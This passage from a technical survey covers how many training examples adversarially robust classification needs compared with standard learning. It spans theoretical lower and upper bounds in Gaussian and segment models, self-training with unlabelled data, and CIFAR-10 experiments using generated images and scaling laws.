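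Ding and colleagues also give an example of two problems with the same input distribution. Let x be uniformly distributed over the cube [0, 1]^d. In the first problem, the label depends on whether the first coordinate exceeds 1/2, and in the second, on whether the average of all the coordinates does. A linear classifier with an offset has zero standard error on both. The average Euclidean distance to the boundary is similar, 0.25 in the first problem and about 0.23 in the second. But the robust error of the perfect classifier is 2ε in the first and at least 1 − 1/(4dε²) in the second. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, these are 10% and at least 99%.

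### Separated data with a constant margin ratio

In the Gaussian and Bernoulli models, the margin bound for standard learning grows with the dimension and obscures how many more samples robust learning needs. The bound does not grow with the dimension on the separated data studied by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, because the Euclidean diameter of that data is at most a constant times the margin. They use the diameter instead of the data norm because their decision boundaries need not pass through the origin. Their lower bound of order d/n on the robust error holds for perturbations of size r in any l_p norm with p > 1, including the l-infinity norm.

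The construction for an l-infinity adversary uses d parallel line segments of length R = 4.5·r√d. Segment i starts at the point with R in coordinate i and zeros elsewhere, and runs in the direction (1, …, 1). Each segment has negative examples in its first part, positive examples in its last part, and an empty gap between them that takes up 4/9 of the segment. The centre of the gap in segment i lies a fraction aᵢ of the way along, where aᵢ is close to 1/2 but is not given to the learner. The hyperplane through the d gap centres classifies everything correctly, and the gaps are just wide enough that it is also robust at radius r.

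The margin is about 2R/9 and the diameter is √3·R, so the ratio of diameter to margin is about 7.8 in any dimension. This is within the theorem's limit of 20, although the printed proof gives only an upper bound of 18√3, or about 31.

For standard accuracy, the boundary may cross each segment anywhere in its gap, so knowing roughly where the gaps are is enough. The classical bound limits the max-margin classifier's expected standard error to order 7.8²/n, which does not depend on d.

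A robust boundary has to cross each gap at its centre, aᵢ. If it crosses segment i at bᵢ instead, the adversary can push some examples at one end of the gap across the boundary. The robust error is at least Σ|aᵢ − bᵢ|/(2d), summed over all segments. To locate a gap, the learner needs examples close to its ends. With n training examples, each segment has about n/d, and the distance from the end of the gap to the nearest example is typically a fraction of order d/n of the segment's length. This uncertainty about every aᵢ leads to a robust error of order d/n.

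The actual proof varies the aᵢ in groups of three so that their average and the width of the gaps stay fixed, which means they provide no information about the individual values.

The theorem covers every learning method and every n, but the printed proof assumes a linear output and a "sufficiently large" n. The assumption about n is restrictive because one of the lemmas requires the aᵢ to differ from 1/2 by at most about 1/d³. The hyperplane that crosses every segment at its midpoint then has a robust error of at most about 2/d³ without any training. The construction can therefore force an error of order d/n only when n is at least of order d⁴, and it does not show how many examples are needed to reach 1% robust error.

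A simple variant closes this gap for the l-infinity norm. It puts only two points on each segment, one just outside each end of the segment's gap, and makes all 2d points equally likely. Independent coin flips set each aᵢ to 1/2 + Δ or 1/2 − Δ, with Δ = 1/(4√d). A linear classifier with no robust errors still exists, and the ratio of diameter to margin is about 6.7 in high dimension.

1. Suppose the training set contains no point from segment i. It then contains no information about aᵢ.
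2. The learned classifier, linear or not, gives the midpoint of the segment some label. If aᵢ = 1/2 + Δ, the adversary can move the segment's negative point to the midpoint. If aᵢ = 1/2 − Δ, it can move the positive point there.
3. Whatever the label is, it is wrong for one of these two cases. With probability at least 1/2, the classifier therefore makes a robust error on one of the segment's two points.

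On average, a share of about e^(−n/d) of the segments is unseen, and the expected robust error is thus at least a quarter of that share. Reaching 1% robust error takes at least about 3.2·d examples, or 32,000 in 10,000 dimensions. Standard learning is trivial on the same data because the hyperplane through the midpoints makes no standard errors, whatever the coin flips were.

### Why the margin bound helps here

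On the segments, the margin bound gives the upper bound for standard learning. It is small enough to prove a gap because the margin ratio stays constant while the lower bound for robust learning grows with d. That lower bound comes from the number of separate places where the learner has to locate the boundary precisely, not from the margin.

The worst-case VC result that linear classifiers can need on the order of d examples does not establish that robust learning needs more examples than standard learning. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that the distributions used to prove it need not have a large margin, so standard learning may be just as hard on them.

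Schmidt and colleagues left open whether the gap can exceed the Gaussian model's factor of √d when a robust classifier exists. It can, since the gap on the segments is of order d.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues contrast this with the bounds of Dan, Wei and Ravikumar for Gaussian classes. Those bounds concern the excess over the lowest possible error, and their gap is proportional to the lowest robust error divided by the lowest standard error. Both errors are zero on the segments, so the gap there has a different source.

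### Classes further apart than the adversary can reach

In the hard distributions, the adversary's radius r is practically the largest that any linear classifier can withstand. When r is further below that limit, Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove an upper bound for robust learning that does not explicitly depend on d. They replace each data point with the set of its allowed perturbations and define the robust margin as the largest possible Euclidean distance between a separating hyperplane and these enlarged classes.

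Their algorithm is a perceptron trained on attacked examples. For each training example it finds the worst allowed perturbation z of x against the current weights, which is easy for a linear classifier. If the weights misclassify z, it adds yz to them. The usual mistake bound then applies with almost no change, because every z lies in the enlarged classes. When the best boundary passes through the origin, the algorithm makes at most (ρ_r/γ_r)² updates, where ρ_r is the largest length of a perturbed point and γ_r the robust margin. Stopping after a random number of examples gives an expected robust error of at most

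(ρ_r/γ_r)²/(n + 1).

The same bound holds for other boundaries, up to a constant, if the diameter of the enlarged classes replaces ρ_r. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also extend the bound to kernel classifiers, which are linear after a fixed transformation of the inputs.

The next table applies this to the two-point variant in the limit of high dimension, for adversaries weaker than r.

| Adversary's budget as a share of r | (Diameter / robust margin)² |
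|---|---|
| 0 (no adversary) | 45 |
| 50% | 198 |
| 90% | 5,500 |
| 99% | 563,000 |
| 100% | unlimited |

At half the radius, the robust guarantee is about four times weaker than the standard one in any high dimension. It weakens quickly near the full radius, where the lower bound of order d applies.

The lower bound for the two-point variant requires a perturbation budget of almost the entire radius r. If the budget is smaller than r by a fraction of slightly more than 1.1/√d (about 1.1% in 10,000 dimensions), the hyperplane through the midpoints has no robust errors on any distribution in the family, so a learner who knows the family needs no examples.

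## Measuring the cost of robustness in samples

Robust learning needs up to about √d times as many examples as standard learning in the Gaussian model, and on the order of d times as many on the line segments. In the worst case over all distributions, it needs at most a constant factor more. These results are compatible because the first two compare sample requirements within a single data model, while the third compares worst-case requirements over all distributions.

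### What a valid comparison needs

The cost of robustness in samples is a ratio of two sample complexities. Showing that it is large takes

- the same distribution, or family of distributions, for both tasks,
- a classifier that reaches the target robust error on it, since otherwise no amount of data is enough,
- a stated error level for each task,
- an upper bound on the standard sample complexity and a lower bound on the robust one.

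Carmon and colleagues set the parameters of the Gaussian model with similar conditions in mind. With noise σ² = √(n₀d) and ε at most 1/2, the classifier with weight vector θ has a standard classification error of at most e^(−√(d/n₀)/2) and a robust classification error of at most e^(−√(d/n₀)/8). For d = 10,000 and n₀ = 1, the bound on the robust error is 0.0004%, so a robust classifier exists and the only difficulty is finding it.

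The comparison by Schmidt and colleagues also meets the conditions, but only when three of their theorems are combined. Theorem 4 gives the upper bound for standard learning, where one example is enough for 1% error. Theorem 6 gives the lower bound for robust learning, but it puts no upper limit on ε. At ε = 5 in 10,000 dimensions, the adversary can almost always move both class centres to the origin, so robust learning fails however much data is available. Theorem 5 rules this out for ε up to 1/4 by showing that the averaging classifier becomes robust with enough data.

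The distributions in Theorems 4 and 6 match closely enough. In Theorem 4, θ has length √d, while in Theorem 6 it is random, but in 10,000 dimensions √d is 100 and the random length is 100 ± 0.7.

The remaining condition is the error level, which differs between the theorems. A reviewer of the paper by Schmidt and colleagues objected to this, but the difference does not cast doubt on the gap's existence.

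The size of the ratio depends on the error levels. Carmon and colleagues compare the n₀ examples that give a standard error of 1/3 with the number that gives a robust error of 0.1%. By the alignment formula, the averaging classifier needs about 9.5·n₀ examples for a standard error of 0.1%. Requiring 0.1% for both tasks would therefore shrink the ratio almost tenfold, although it would still grow with the dimension at the same rate.

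### Which learners and which perturbations count

A lower bound applies to a particular set of learning methods. In the Bernoulli model, linear classifiers need many examples to be robust, while thresholded linear classifiers need only one. In 2019 Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro found a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner, meaning one that must output a classifier from the class itself, can learn robustly from any number of examples. Even minimizing the robust error on the training set, as adversarial training attempts to do, fails for this class.

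*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) cites this result as evidence that the robust sample complexity can be infinite. The linear bounds proved in 2026 by Montasser and by Hanneke and Shaeiri limit that conclusion to proper learners. Their methods take a vote among many robustly trained classifiers, and the vote need not belong to the class. For a large share of inputs, each classifier may misclassify some perturbation. But Montasser proves that for most inputs, no single perturbation causes more than a small share of the classifiers to fail.

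The vote requires extra computation because Montasser's algorithm trains a number of classifiers proportional to the dual VC dimension, which can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1 for a class of VC dimension d. For some classes, a learner that can only call a robust training routine needs that many calls, even with unlimited data. For linear classifiers, the dual VC dimension is only d, and proper learning already works.

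*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* also considers classifiers that must be right on all but a small share of an input's perturbations. For some hypothesis classes, this relaxation reduces the sample complexity to that of standard learning, however small the share.

The Gaussian model shows a similar effect. Suppose each coordinate of the perturbation is uniformly random between −ε and ε. For a weight vector of length 1, the score then changes by about ε/√3, which is 0.14 for ε = 1/4. In 100 million dimensions with σ = 50, the classifier built from one example has scores of 200 ± 50. Its error rises only from 0.0032% to 0.0034% if we also count the points that it misclassifies under more than one in a million of these random perturbations. The worst perturbation lowers the score by about 2,000. Robustness therefore requires more training examples in this model only because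 of an extremely small share of the allowed perturbations.

### The adversarial signal-to-noise ratio

Whether a robust classifier exists depends on more than the usual measures of difficulty. Dan and colleagues replace them with a single number. Their model has two Gaussian classes with centres θ and −θ and any common covariance matrix, and their adversary may use any norm. For the round noise of the Gaussian model, the standard signal-to-noise ratio is the distance between the centres in units of the noise,

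r₀ = 2‖θ‖₂/σ.

The lowest possible standard error is Φ(−r₀/2). The adversary can shift one centre by an allowed perturbation z and the other by −z. The adversarial signal-to-noise ratio is what remains after the most damaging shift,

r = 2 · min over allowed z of ‖θ − z‖₂/σ.

Dan and colleagues simplify a result of Bhagoji and colleagues to show that the best robust classifier is linear, with weight vector θ − z and robust error Φ(−r/2). For other covariance matrices, one measures length relative to the noise in each direction and multiplies θ − z by the inverse covariance matrix.

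They illustrate the difference between r₀ and r with two models that have σ = 1 and an l-infinity adversary with budget 6/√d. One has the mean (6/√d)·(1, …, 1) and the other has the mean (6, 0, …, 0). Both means have length 6, so r₀ = 12 and the lowest standard error is about 10^(−9) in both. (The paper prints 10^(−8).)

| Mean vector, d = 10,000 | r₀ | r | Lowest standard error | Lowest robust error |
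|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.06, …, 0.06) | 12 | 0 | 10^(−9) | 50% |
| (6, 0, …, 0) | 12 | 11.88 | 10^(−9) | 1.4·10^(−9) |

In the model with equal coordinates, the adversary can cancel the entire mean, so no classifier does better than guessing, while in the other model the attack has little effect. A margin bound for standard learning cannot distinguish the two models.

### Why standard and robust learning share a rate

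Dan and colleagues measure learning by the excess risk, the learned classifier's robust error minus the lowest possible one. Their method estimates the mean and the covariance matrix from the training set, computes the most damaging shift for these estimates, and uses the resulting formula for the best weight vector. For large n, its excess risk is at most of order

e^(−r²/8) · r · d/n.

This rate has a simple explanation.

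1. A linear classifier's robust error is Φ(−t), where t is its average score after the attack divided by the noise in the score. The largest possible t is r/2.
2. The estimates are off by an amount of order √(d/n). Since t is at its maximum for the best weight vector, a small error in the weights lowers t only by an amount proportional to the square of that error, at most of order r·d/n.
3. A small drop in t raises the error by the drop multiplied by the normal density at r/2, which is e^(−r²/8)/√(2π).

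For the lower bound, Dan and colleagues turn every standard problem into a robust one. For an l-infinity adversary, they take a standard problem with mean μ′ and signal-to-noise ratio r and move each nonzero coordinate of μ′ away from zero by ε. The new problem has adversarial signal-to-noise ratio r. The adversary can always shift the new centres back to μ′ and −μ′, so any classifier's robust error on the new problem is at least its standard error on the original. Both problems have the same lowest error, Φ(−r/2), so the same inequality holds for the excess risk.

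Robust learning at ratio r is therefore at least as hard as standard learning at ratio r. A known lower bound for standard learning completes the proof and gives a bound of order e^(−r²/8)·d/n, up to factors that matter less than the exponential for large r. The factor d/n appears in both tasks because the learner has to estimate d unknown coordinates from n examples, and the adversary changes only the distance between the classes.

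Robustness multiplies the excess risk by roughly

e^((r₀² − r²)/8).

(The exponent in the paper's informal formula has the opposite sign, but the accompanying text draws the right conclusion.) For σ = 1 and a Euclidean adversary with budget ε, this factor equals e^(ε‖θ‖₂ − ε²/2). With ‖θ‖₂ = 5, it is 2.7 for ε = 0.2, 90 for ε = 1 and about 3,000 for ε = 2. Dan and colleagues conclude that the factor can range from constant to exponential in d, depending on the budget and the length of the mean.

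### Fixed error or excess risk

At large n, the excess risk is proportional to 1/n, so the same factor, apart from powers of r, is also the ratio between the numbers of examples that standard and robust learning need to reach the same excess risk. This ratio can differ greatly from the ratio between the numbers they need to reach a fixed error.

The following calculation sets θ = (1, …, 1), σ = 0.5·d^(1/4) and ε = 1/4, and uses the averaging classifier, for which r = (1 − ε)r₀.

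| Dimension d | r₀ | r | Ratio of sample sizes at 1% error | Ratio at equal, very small excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40 | 30 | 3 | about 10^38 |
| 1,000,000 | 126 | 95 | 15 | about 10^380 |
| 100,000,000 | 400 | 300 | 117 | about 10^3800 |

The last column has no practical meaning. In 10,000 dimensions, the lowest errors for both tasks are below 10^(−50), so the column compares how quickly two learners approach negligible errors.

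The rate also applies only when n is well above d. Inserting n = 1, d = 10,000 and r = 30 into the upper bound gives an excess risk of about 10^(−43), whereas the actual robust error from one example is 53%. Dan and colleagues state their bounds for n tending to infinity, and the bounds cannot be used to find the sample sizes at which the Gaussian model first becomes robustly learnable.

Dan and colleagues object that the regime chosen by Schmidt and colleagues is "low-noise by design". Comparing sample sizes at a fixed error is straightforward in that regime because the lowest standard and robust errors are both far below 1%. With more noise, a fixed error target can be misleading. The next table keeps θ = (1, …, 1) and ε = 1/4 but sets σ = √d/2, so r₀ = 4 and r = 3. This raises the lowest standard error to 2.3% and the lowest robust error to 6.7%. The sample sizes are again for the averaging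 classifier in high dimension.

| Target | Standard learning | Robust learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% error | 0.09·d | 0.28·d | 3.0 |
| 10% error | 0.17·d | 0.71·d | 4.1 |
| 7% error | 0.30·d | 7.6·d | 25 |
| 5% error | 0.52·d | impossible | – |
| 1 percentage point above the lowest error | 1.4·d | 2.4·d | 1.7 |

The fixed-error ratio grows without limit as the target approaches 6.7%, because the target becomes unattainable. The excess-risk ratio stays moderate and tends to 1.8 as the excess shrinks. This is close to the margin-predicted ratio of 16/9 only by coincidence, since the margin-predicted ratio hardly depends on the noise. A fixed error is the more useful measure when the lowest robust error is well below the target. Excess risk is more useful when the lowest robust error is substantial and data are plentiful, because it separates the error that more examples can remove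 from the rest.

The excess error also depends on which benchmark is subtracted. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reviews bounds that subtract the lowest robust error, the lowest robust error among linear classifiers, or the lowest standard error. In the model of the last table, the excess over the lowest standard error is always at least 4.4 percentage points, so the sample size needed to reach a smaller excess would be infinite.

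### Labelled and unlabelled examples

Counting examples also hides what the learner needs from them. Three papers from 2019 show that in the Gaussian model, nearly all of the additional examples can come without labels. Carmon and colleagues and Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, analyse essentially the same algorithm, known as self-training:

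1. Build the averaging classifier from the labelled examples.
2. Use it to assign a label, called a pseudo-label, to each unlabelled input.
3. Multiply each unlabelled input by its pseudo-label and use the average as the final weight vector.

Uesato and colleagues prove that for σ up to d^(1/4)/32, one labelled example and a constant times ε²√d unlabelled ones give a robust error of at most 1% with high probability. Carmon and colleagues prove a version for noisier data. With σ² = √(n₀d), n₀ labelled examples and

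288 · n₀ · ε²√(d/n₀)

unlabelled ones give an expected robust error of at most 0.1%, provided that ε²√(d/n₀) exceeds a certain constant.

The algorithm works because standard accuracy requires few labelled examples in this model. If a share q of the pseudo-labels is wrong, the final weight vector is about (1 − 2q)θ plus noise of the usual size. The learner then needs 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many inputs to match the result with true labels. In 100 million dimensions with σ = 50, one labelled example gives q = 0.003%, so 117 unlabelled inputs are practically as good as 117 labelled ones. With σ = 100, q is 16% and the learner needs about 2.1 times as many inputs. The constant in Carmon and colleagues' theorem is 72 times larger than the one for labelled data because the proof only uses that 1 − 2q is at least 1/6, which gives a factor of 36, and loses another factor of 2.

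In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) first find the direction along which the unlabelled inputs have the largest average squared projection. This is close to the direction of θ or −θ, and they use the one labelled example only at the end, to choose between the two. They prove that on the order of d unlabelled inputs are enough to reach 1% robust error for ε up to 1/2.

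This method probably needs fewer than order d inputs. The inner product of two unlabelled inputs is about d if they belong to the same class and −d if they do not, with a noise standard deviation of about c²d. For c = 0.5, the two cases are eight standard deviations apart, so the inputs form two distinct groups even without labels. The direction of largest spread is then almost the averaging classifier's weight vector, up to its sign, and order √d inputs should be enough.

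One labelled example is also the minimum, since the inputs have the same distribution for θ and −θ. The total number of inputs still cannot fall much. A learner with labelled data can ignore the labels, so the lower bound of order ε²√d/ln d applies to the total number of labelled and unlabelled examples. Robustness in the Gaussian model therefore requires more inputs but almost no additional labels.

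Part of this argument holds for any distribution. Zhai and colleagues show that the robust error is at most the probability that some allowed perturbation changes the classifier's output plus the probability that the classifier mislabels the unperturbed input. Estimating the first probability requires no labels. For the averaging classifier with 100 examples in 100 million dimensions, the first probability accounts for practically all of the 75% robust error.

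The unlabelled inputs must be relevant to the task. Carmon and colleagues consider a pool in which only a share α of the inputs comes from the two classes and the rest is noise around the origin. The signal in the average shrinks by the factor α while the noise stays the same, so self-training needs 1/α² times as many inputs in total, or a hundred times as many if one input in ten is relevant.

In the worst-case theory, the reduction in labels from using unlabeled data depends on whether a perfect robust classifier exists. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) summarizes a 2022 result by Attias and colleagues for semi-supervised learning, in which the learner gets both labeled and unlabeled data. If some classifier in the class makes no robust errors, the number of labels needed depends on the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible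 way while giving each point and all its perturbations the same label. This number can be far below the VC dimension. Without a perfect robust classifier, no such guarantee is possible.

### When more data widens the gap

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) report in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models* that more data can also increase the difference between robust and standard classifiers. This gap is the loss in performance on unperturbed inputs due to adversarial training, not a robust error or a sample complexity.

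The analysis uses Gaussian classes and a linear loss, equal to minus the score, with every weight limited to between −W and W. Let aⱼ be the average of the j-th signed coordinate over the training set. Standard training sets wⱼ to W or −W, according to the sign of aⱼ. Adversarial training maximizes wⱼaⱼ − ε|wⱼ|, so it makes the same choice if |aⱼ| exceeds ε and sets wⱼ to zero otherwise. The gap is the difference between the two classifiers' average scores on fresh, unperturbed inputs.

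For coordinates with the same mean m > 0 and noise σ, Chen and colleagues prove that

- if ε is below m, the gap grows at least until n reaches the larger of 1.5·(σ/m)² and 2 ln(1/(1 − ε/m))·(σ/m)², and later shrinks to zero,
- if ε is above m, the gap grows for every n.

In the second case, adversarial training eventually sets all the weights to zero, and the gap tends to Wdm, half the limit printed in the paper. The paper reports the same two regimes in the Bernoulli model, apart from small oscillations.

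The gap in linear loss can grow even when no inputs are misclassified. For d = 100 million, m = 1, σ = 50 and ε = 1/4, the theorem guarantees that the gap grows with the number of training examples up to 3,750. At 3,750 examples, the gap is about 2% of the largest possible average score, and both classifiers have a standard error of practically zero. The adversarially trained classifier also has a robust error of practically zero, so the additional data have made it robust. When ε exceeds m in every coordinate, the adversary can merge the two classes, and the comparison fails the condition that a robust classifier exists.

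In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) study how an adversarially trained classifier's loss on unperturbed inputs changes with more training data. They state that more data always lowers this loss when the adversary is weak, and eventually raises it once ε reaches the mean. Their theorem also covers a medium regime, with ε slightly below the mean, in which the loss falls, rises and falls again.

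The medium regime does not follow from the training problem in their paper. When ε is below m, more data makes aⱼ more likely to exceed ε and less likely to fall below −ε, so the expected loss decreases with every additional example. The loss rises only if one gives coordinates with |aⱼ| below ε a weight of the wrong sign instead of zero. The same substitution would produce the doubled limit in the earlier paper.

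Min and colleagues also construct a case in which more data increases the standard classification error. The inputs lie in N columns, each with a positive point at height m and a negative point at height −m. The classifier sets a boundary height for each column. Among equally good heights, the learner uses the one closest to zero.

With no data, every boundary is at zero and every point is classified correctly. Suppose that ε is larger than 2m but below 1/2, so that perturbations do not reach neighbouring columns. If the learner sees a positive point, it lowers that column's boundary to m − ε to protect the point, which places the boundary below the column's negative point. Each column with training data therefore has a standard error of 1/2, and the expected error after n examples is

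½ · (1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ).

With 100 columns, this is 5% after 10 examples and 32% after 100. But the adversary can move both points of any column to height zero, so no classifier can have a robust error below 1/2. The learner is giving up standard accuracy to try to get below that bound.

Even when some robust learning is possible, the trade-off between robust and standard accuracy can also leave a gap in standard error that more data does not remove. In the 50-dimensional simulation of Dan and colleagues, the best standard classifier has a standard error of 18%, while the best robust classifier, which uses only the first coordinate, has a standard error of 27%. A learner that aims for the lowest robust error approaches this 27% as its training set grows. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a similar result for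 a type of neural network. After adversarial training, the network's standard error can stay a constant amount above the lowest possible value, even with unlimited data.

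## Training-set size and robustness in image classifiers

Researchers don't know the exact distribution of real photographs, so they cannot use a formula to calculate how many images a robust classifier needs. Instead, they train neural networks on image sets of different sizes and attack the trained networks. They usually report accuracy (100% minus the error). Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true value, because there is no simple expression for the worst perturbation of a neural network's input, and a better attack may find errors that an earlier one missed.

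### The 2018 experiments

Schmidt and colleagues attacked their networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches for a harmful perturbation in small steps. Each step moves every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the network's loss, then brings any pixel more than ε from its original value back to that limit. Adversarial training used 20 steps on MNIST and 10 on the colour images, and testing used 20 on every dataset.

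On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, a network trained in this way correctly classified nearly all attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images. Its standard test accuracy was about 87%, which the paper's text misprints as the standard error. The network was therefore flexible enough to be robust on the training set, but its robustness did not carry over to new images. On MNIST, robust test accuracy was about 90%, close to robust training accuracy.

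Schmidt and colleagues measured the effect of training-set size by training networks on nested subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographed house-number digits. For each subset and attack strength, they took the best test accuracy over several training settings. Ordinary training usually gave the best standard accuracy, and training against the largest perturbations nearly always gave the best robust accuracy. On all three data sets, networks needed far more training images to reach a given accuracy with an adversary than without one. Only SVHN was large enough to show both standard and robust accuracy levelling off, and standard accuracy levelled off much earlier.

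These curves describe particular learning methods, so unlike the lower bound for the Gaussian model, they leave open whether a different algorithm would need fewer images. On MNIST, for example, Schmidt and colleagues replaced the network's first layer with two fixed thresholding filters that output max(0, x − ε) and max(0, x − (1 − ε)) for a pixel of brightness x between 0 and 1. Both filters output 0 for a black pixel, even after an attack has brightened it by ε. With this layer, the networks needed significantly fewer images to become robust, and at ε = 0.1 even ordinary training gave nearly the best robustness known at the time. The original network could have learned the same filters from data, so the reduction came from building in knowledge about the images. On CIFAR-10, whose pixels are not mostly black or white, the layer made no significant difference.

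### Adding real and generated images

Later results are easier to compare because most researchers use the same test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, evaluates networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, the attacks can change each colour channel of a pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness steps (an l-infinity budget of ε = 8/255). An ordinarily trained network on the leaderboard has 94.78% standard accuracy but 0% robust accuracy, while an adversarially trained network from 2018 has 44.04% robust accuracy.

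In 2019, self-training produced the first large gains from more data. In the Gaussian model, this method needs almost no additional labels. Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to CIFAR-10 and reached 59.53% robust accuracy. Uesato and colleagues reached 56.03% with a similar approach.

From 2021, researchers also used diffusion models, which learn from existing images to generate new ones. The next table shows RobustBench results for one architecture, WideResNet-70-16, which has a depth of 70 and a relative width of 16.

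| Images added to CIFAR-10 | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Real photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 1 million generated | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million from a newer generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The first two rows give the most direct comparison because they come from the same 2020 paper, while the other rows also differ in training details. In that comparison, the additional photographs raised robust accuracy by almost 9 percentage points.

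Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) produced the last row in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, and also ran an experiment in which only the number of generated images changed. They trained a smaller network, WideResNet-28-10, for 400 epochs of 50,000 images each, 70% of which were generated.

| Generated images available | Robust accuracy at the best epoch | Robust accuracy at the last epoch |
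|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Without generated images, robust test accuracy peaks early and then falls by 9 points while robust training accuracy keeps rising. This pattern, called robust overfitting, disappears at around 500,000 generated images.

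Beyond that number, more images help little. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the smaller network's limited capacity, but the length of training also matters. Training for 400 epochs uses only 14 million generated images, so most of a pool of 50 million goes unused. In their experiments with 20 million generated images and larger batches, training the same architecture for 2,400 epochs instead of 400 raised robust accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31%.

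The quality of the generated images also matters. Researchers measure it with the FID score, a statistical distance between generated and real images that is zero for a perfect match. One million poor images, with a score of 35.5, gave a robust accuracy of 57.78%, lower than the 58.85% from 100,000 good ones.

### What a generated image adds

For CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues used an existing generator trained only on the original training set. Its output depends only on that set and random numbers, so it contains no new information about the population. In terms of sample complexity, their best classifier therefore learned from 50,000 examples, and it reached 70.69% robust accuracy.

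In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues suggested that CIFAR-10 might be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly. That may be true of the training method they used, but the same 50,000 images contain enough information to train a much more robust classifier, so part of the apparent shortage of data was due to the method.

In the Gaussian model, generated examples do not improve the averaging classifier. If a learner estimates θ by the mean of n signed examples, generates millions of new examples around that estimate, and averages them, it gets the original estimate back, with the same robust error. A diffusion model can do better on photographs because its design includes assumptions that suit images, much as soft-thresholding uses prior knowledge about θ.

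A diffusion model may be able to contribute more than generated images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses the model's internal representations as an additional training signal. Aligning a classifier's representations with them consistently improved adversarial training across several data sets.

### Separating data from model size and compute

The best results combine more images with larger networks and longer training, but some comparisons isolate the effect of network size. With one million generated images and the same number of epochs, Wang and colleagues measured 63.35% robust accuracy for WideResNet-28-10 and 65.54% for the larger WideResNet-70-16. RobustBench also lists three networks from one paper, each trained with 100 million generated images, whose robust accuracy rises with size from 58.50% to 63.38% to 66.10%.

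Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted a formula to the results of many training runs. Their networks had between 6 and 316 million parameters, and the training sets had between 5 and 100 million generated images of varying quality. With N parameters and D images, the loss on a mixture of ordinary and attacked test images is approximately

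A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. E is the loss that remains however large the network and training set become. Image quality affects B and E. In one version of the fit, E is 0.48 for perfect images and 0.56 for images with an FID score of 1.76, close to the best available. An unlimited supply of slightly imperfect images therefore does not fully replace real ones.

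Training takes about 7,822·N·D arithmetic operations. The usual estimate for language models is 6·N·D, where D is the number of pieces of text instead of images. According to the formula, as the compute budget grows, N and D should increase at about the same rate as each other if the images are good. For the poorest images, more of the budget should go into a larger network.

Bartoldson and colleagues tested this advice with the same amount of compute that Wang and colleagues had used to set the previous record of 70.69% robust accuracy. They trained a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million and used the compute this saved to train on more images. It reached 71.59%, so the earlier network had been too large for the amount of data it was trained on.

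With more compute, they reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% standard accuracy, using 300 million different generated images and more than 10^21 operations. This result still led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in April 2026. CIFAR-100 has the same number of original training images, divided among 100 classes. Its best RobustBench result at that date was still the 42.66% robust accuracy that Wang and colleagues reached with 50 million generated images.

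The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Matching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, a billion times the compute of the record run. This is a very long extrapolation from results for one type of network and one training method.

A small human study supports a limit on robust accuracy below 100%. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the best network. If people would classify all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%. Using these answers and those of the AI model GPT-4, Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognizable or made the image look like another class. Without these images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%.

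Invalid images complicate measuring how many training images robustness requires. At ε = 8/255, a robust error of 1% on the original labels may be impossible for any classifier, in which case counting the images needed to reach it would be meaningless. The human figure does not establish the lowest possible error, because the attack targeted the network, and an attack aimed at people could fool them more often.

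*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) covers much larger data sets but a different kind of robustness. It tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks included geometric masks, corrupted images and changes of artistic style. The attacker had no access to the model's internals, and the size of the change was not bounded in any norm.

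The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors. It falls by an average of 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data. Over the whole range of data sizes, the fitted rate falls only from about 36% to 23%. A tenfold increase in model size goes with a drop of 13.4 points. Larger models also tend to have more training data (correlation 0.59), so these two figures do not fully separate the effects of model size and data size. How the data were chosen also mattered. The attack success rate against the best model, DINOv2-G, was 10.3%, and models trained on about 155 times as many images came close but did not beat it.

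### Margins in trained networks

In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) tested whether margins and other quantities measured on the training set predict how well a network's robustness carries over to new images. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 with different architectures, training methods and other settings. The robust generalization gap, which is the robust error on test images minus the robust error on training images, ranged from 0 to 70 percentage points across these networks. They measured robust error with 10-step PGD because running AutoAttack on every network would have taken too much computation.

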